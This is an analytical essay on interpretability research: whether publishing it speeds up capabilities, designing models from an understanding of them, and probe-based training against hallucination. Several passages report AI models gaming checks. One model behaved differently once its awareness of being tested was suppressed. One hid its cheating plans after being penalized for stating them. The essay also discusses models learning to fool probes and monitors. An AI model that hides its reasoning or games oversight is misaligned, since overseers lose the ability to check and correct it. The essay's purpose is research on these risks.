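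Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought that no general rule would work. They proposed that researchers weigh how much each finding helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities, show the risky ones first to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They accepted that research on the internals of particular networks had led to very few capability gains, but said this might only mean that interpretability was still too far behind to be useful for anything. They also expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so a series of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next one was safe. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, told them that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, and that newcomers worry about this far too much.

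Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, were more worried. They advised researchers to prefer safer topics, such as an AI's values rather than its plans, because insight into how an AI plans could help people improve its planning. They considered tools that let an AI interpret itself especially dangerous, since the AI might use them to improve itself.

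One cited example of the risk is DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which showed how to balance a model's size against its training data. But that result is a scaling law, which researchers measure without learning what any network computes. Counting such results as interpretability makes the field's record look more dangerous than it is.

Under Wache's post, one commenter argued that interpretability was bad on balance because any finding will mostly help capabilities, which are easier than alignment and have far more people working on them. Another replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment, which nobody can solve, could be worth a great deal. This reply seems right, and it fits the Qwen case, where trial and error had found the same gate. But it only supports interpretability work if that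 work produces such an approach.

The most common reply to all these worries was to point to the track record. In another discussion from 2023, a researcher challenged critics to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research had decisively influenced, and estimated the spillover so far at practically zero. The challenge is still hard to meet. GatedNorm's contribution was modest and probably not decisive, and the influence of induction heads is too diffuse to measure. But the broader claim that nothing from interpretability lasts in large models no longer holds. Spillover may also be larger than it looks, because the companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish their architectures.

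This calls for a little more caution than in 2019, by Olah's condition about timing. It is less clear that secrecy among safety researchers would help. The people who found the outliers work for an AI developer, studied its models to improve them, and published the results. Soares's network would not have stopped them, and Soares thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. A safety researcher who withholds such a finding may only delay it until a developer looks for the same thing.

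## Whether models can be designed from an understanding of them

Most of the progress since 2019 came from scale and new training methods. Developers kept the basic transformer and made it much larger. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings came first from people's preferences and later also from automatic checks on code and mathematics, which *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes as critical to the models' success.

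Neither neural architecture search nor interpretability contributed much, so Olah was right that the existing style of machine learning would be hard to beat, though the rival named in the 2019 post did not matter. In February 2026, Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability startup Goodfire, still described training as guess-and-check in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

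### How much people can understand

Designing models deliberately requires understanding them, and the field's largest teams have become less hopeful of understanding them completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that must be solved to get from today's systems to a safe AGI. It now picks problems that suit its skills and measures progress on test tasks to tell whether a method works.

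The team had some reason to distrust its older methods. Earlier in 2025 it had tested sparse autoencoders, second models that re-express a network's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Many researchers had hoped that these would break networks into understandable parts, but the autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than simple probes, which are small classifiers that predict a single property from a network's internal activity.

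A result from Anthropic also influenced Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and described it in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had measured no misaligned behavior in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often detected that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers learned something important about the model without explaining most of what it computes. By his interview with Wiblin that summer, Nanda had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering. He thought that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would help, as long as other safety methods covered what was missed.

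One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair defense of basic research, but it doesn't make deliberate design likely soon.

Dario Amodei had been more optimistic in April 2025. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can't stop the progress of AI but can still steer it. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, which is a goal for auditing models rather than deliberately designing them.

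### Cammarata's case that networks are legible

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, makes the strongest recent argument for optimism. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that much of the field gave up on reading networks directly because it misread some early evidence.

That evidence concerned neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, researchers would learn almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron, and they would have to separate the concepts before studying the network. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common.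 He also rejects the original example of superposition, which he and Olah found in 2019. In that example, a car feature spreads into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons can recover it, but he says no later neuron reads that combination.

In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

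Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90 percent of these outputs had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though with weaker tools and an older model. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

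If he is right, Olah's forecast needs an unexpected amendment. Engineers made the architectural changes to help deep networks learn, and the changes happened to make the networks easier to understand. In this case black-box progress helped interpretability, the reverse of the influence people were debating in 2019. It would also mean that stronger models aren't necessarily harder to understand.

Critics doubt that the essay shows this much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models,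 and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things. A person can say what each neuron responds to without being able to explain how billions of connections between neurons lead a model to write a proof or tell a lie. Understanding how the connections produce behavior matters more for deliberate design, because a designer has to predict what a change to the network will do.

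Labels for neurons can also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

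Goodfire has done some of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with random directions in the network and checked whether written descriptions could predict when a neuron would fire. They also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, so a reader can ignore most of the activity at any moment and lose little. A small rise in average loss can still hide a large change in rare behavior, which is often what safety researchers care about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thought the work was good but pointed out that the field was started partly to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

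### Steering what a model learns

The closest thing to deliberate design in practice is what Goodfire calls intentional design. Olah's 2019 curvature example involved changing an architecture by adding neurons where a model needed them. Goodfire instead leaves the architecture alone and tries to control what the model learns from each piece of data.

McGrath's example is a text that solves simple math problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at math and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire starts from the gradient, the list of small changes that would lower the loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient with respect to the model's internal activity at token $t$, $f_i$ the direction that a sparse autoencoder assigns to feature $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ the strength of that feature at that token. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the feature's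 score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(f_i \cdot g_t).$$

A score far from zero means that the text strongly affects that feature. Because features have plain-language labels, a person can see that the text affects both arithmetic and pirate speech, and choose to keep only the effect on arithmetic.

Acting on that choice is harder, because deleting the pirate part of the gradient leads the model to learn another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that remove the pressure to learn something instead of blocking the learning.

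Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used measurements of a model's internal activity to guide its training. The researchers took the model's average activity when it showed a trait, such as flattering the user, and subtracted its average activity when it didn't. The difference gave them a direction for the trait. They could then flag training data likely to push a model in that direction. They could also add the direction during training, so that the model's weights had to change less to fit bad data, and remove it afterward. In small open models, this limited the unwanted trait with little loss of general ability.

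McGrath expects intentional design to make training safer and to give a dramatically better return on computing power. He compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. His view is close to Olah's first premise, in which the safety benefit and the speed-up arrive together. The expected efficiency gain also gives developers a commercial reason to want the method. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, from November 2026, reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

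McGrath writes that the methods can so far shape only relatively simple behaviors and rewire small circuits, and that progress depends on how well people can interpret models.

### An experiment on false claims

In its most detailed demonstration, Goodfire tried to make a model hallucinate less, that is, state fewer falsehoods as fact. Hallucinations are hard to train away with reinforcement learning because someone has to check every claim. Prasad and colleagues used the model's internal activity, which often indicates that a claim is doubtful even when the text doesn't.

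The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with about 12 billion parameters, and roughly 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the individual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's internal activity, one to find the claims and one to estimate the chance that each was false.

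When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it in a separate context. Two further probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had fixed the problem. Their scores were multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic to give the reward for reinforcement learning, so an unreadable response couldn't earn a high reward just by scoring well on the probes. Scoring a response with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with Gemini.

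The researchers compared several versions with the original model:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original model with the monitoring probes, corrections inserted in its answers | about 31% |
| Trained model, corrections kept outside its answers | 31% |
| Trained model, best of 32 corrections inserted in its answers | 58% |

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the full system would leave about 42. The untrained model with the same monitoring would leave about 69, which means much of the benefit came without reinforcement learning.

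Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed a claim, and 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which apparently made it more careful in the rest of the answer. Running the trained model without the probes would therefore give an improvement much smaller than 58 points.

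The experiment improved both safety and capability, in a narrow sense. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and a better product. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the training didn't make the model more capable in general. But the method could improve capabilities more than it did here. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer, and a reward that takes little compute to calculate would extend it to many of the other tasks that developers still find hard to train models on.

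This is only a partial example of deliberate design. The researchers knew that the model carried information about its own errors and where to read it, but they did not need to know how the model produced it. They still chose probes and settings by testing which performed best.

### Training a model to fool the tool

Hubinger's 2019 post already named the main danger in using interpretability during training, which is that a model may learn to look right to the tool without being right. The danger is easiest to see when trainers penalize the probe's score directly. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the internal activity of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $p$ is the probe's estimate that something is wrong, they minimize

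$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, p\big(h_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower the second term by making the model behave better. It can also do so by moving the telltale activity to somewhere the probe doesn't read, which is often a smaller change. McGrath accepts that naive versions of this training fail in just this way.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$. The new model writes a response $y$, the frozen copy reads it, and the reward depends on $p(h_{\theta_0}(y))$. The new model can change $y$ but not $h_{\theta_0}$, so it gains nothing by rearranging its own internals. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probes could still detect hallucinations when run on the trained model.

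This is good evidence that the simplest version of the worry is too broad, but weaker evidence about dangerous models. The new model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, and a more capable model might be better at finding such text. The researchers could also check claims by having Gemini look them up on the web, but nobody has a similar way to check whether an advanced model is secretly pursuing its own goal.

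Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in his 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability was far from being able to catch a deceptive model and that other ways of preventing deception looked more practical. If trainers can't reliably find deception, they can't use interpretability to train it away either, and training against a probe that finds only obvious cases would reward subtle deception. Probes are now useful, which weakens his broader pessimism, but progress since 2023 hasn't yet answered this objection.

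*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes a related experiment at OpenAI that went worse than Goodfire's. Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Unlike Goodfire, they monitored text rather than internal activity, and they applied the penalty directly to the reasoning they were monitoring, with no equivalent of Goodfire's frozen copy. Still, the result shows that ordinary training pressure can produce concealment that no one intended.

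Critics in the forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* thought Goodfire's plan to choose among parts of the gradient would have the same problem. One argued that it could work only if people correctly interpreted every part, and that otherwise the pressure would go into the parts they didn't understand. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The first objection is similar to Pace's story about prisoners who dig where nobody is watching. But it is a little too broad, because ordinary training also puts pressure on parts that nobody understands, without anyone trying to see where the pressure goes. Intentional design adds the risk of losing a tool that people might otherwise have used as a check.

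McGrath takes that risk seriously. Amodei had proposed keeping interpretability as a test set, a check that plays no part in training, and McGrath suggests training with one group of tools and testing with another. Whether this works depends on how many of the same faults the two groups miss. If two tools each miss 10 percent of faults independently, only 1 percent will escape both, but if they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Training with the first tool also favors the faults it misses, so a developer would need evidence that the second tool catches those in particular. McGrath presents the idea as one possible solution among many and says that Goodfire will invest in studying the problem.

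### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

The risk of spoiling these tools matters more now than it did in 2019, because developers are becoming less able to check models by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the change in his team's work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, Anthropic wants monitors that inspect that internal activity directly. A developer that trained against those monitors could damage one of the few checks it has left.

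Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Deliberate design was supposed to prevent this kind of failure, since someone who understood what a model was learning should be able to tell a general disposition from a habit tied to a few situations.

Anthropic's team plans to study how models generalize, alongside its monitoring work and investigations of particular incidents. It hopes to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and it mostly favors research that could help within 6 to 18 months. If the research on generalization succeeds, developers could decide how to train a model with a better idea of the results, without first having to explain the whole network.
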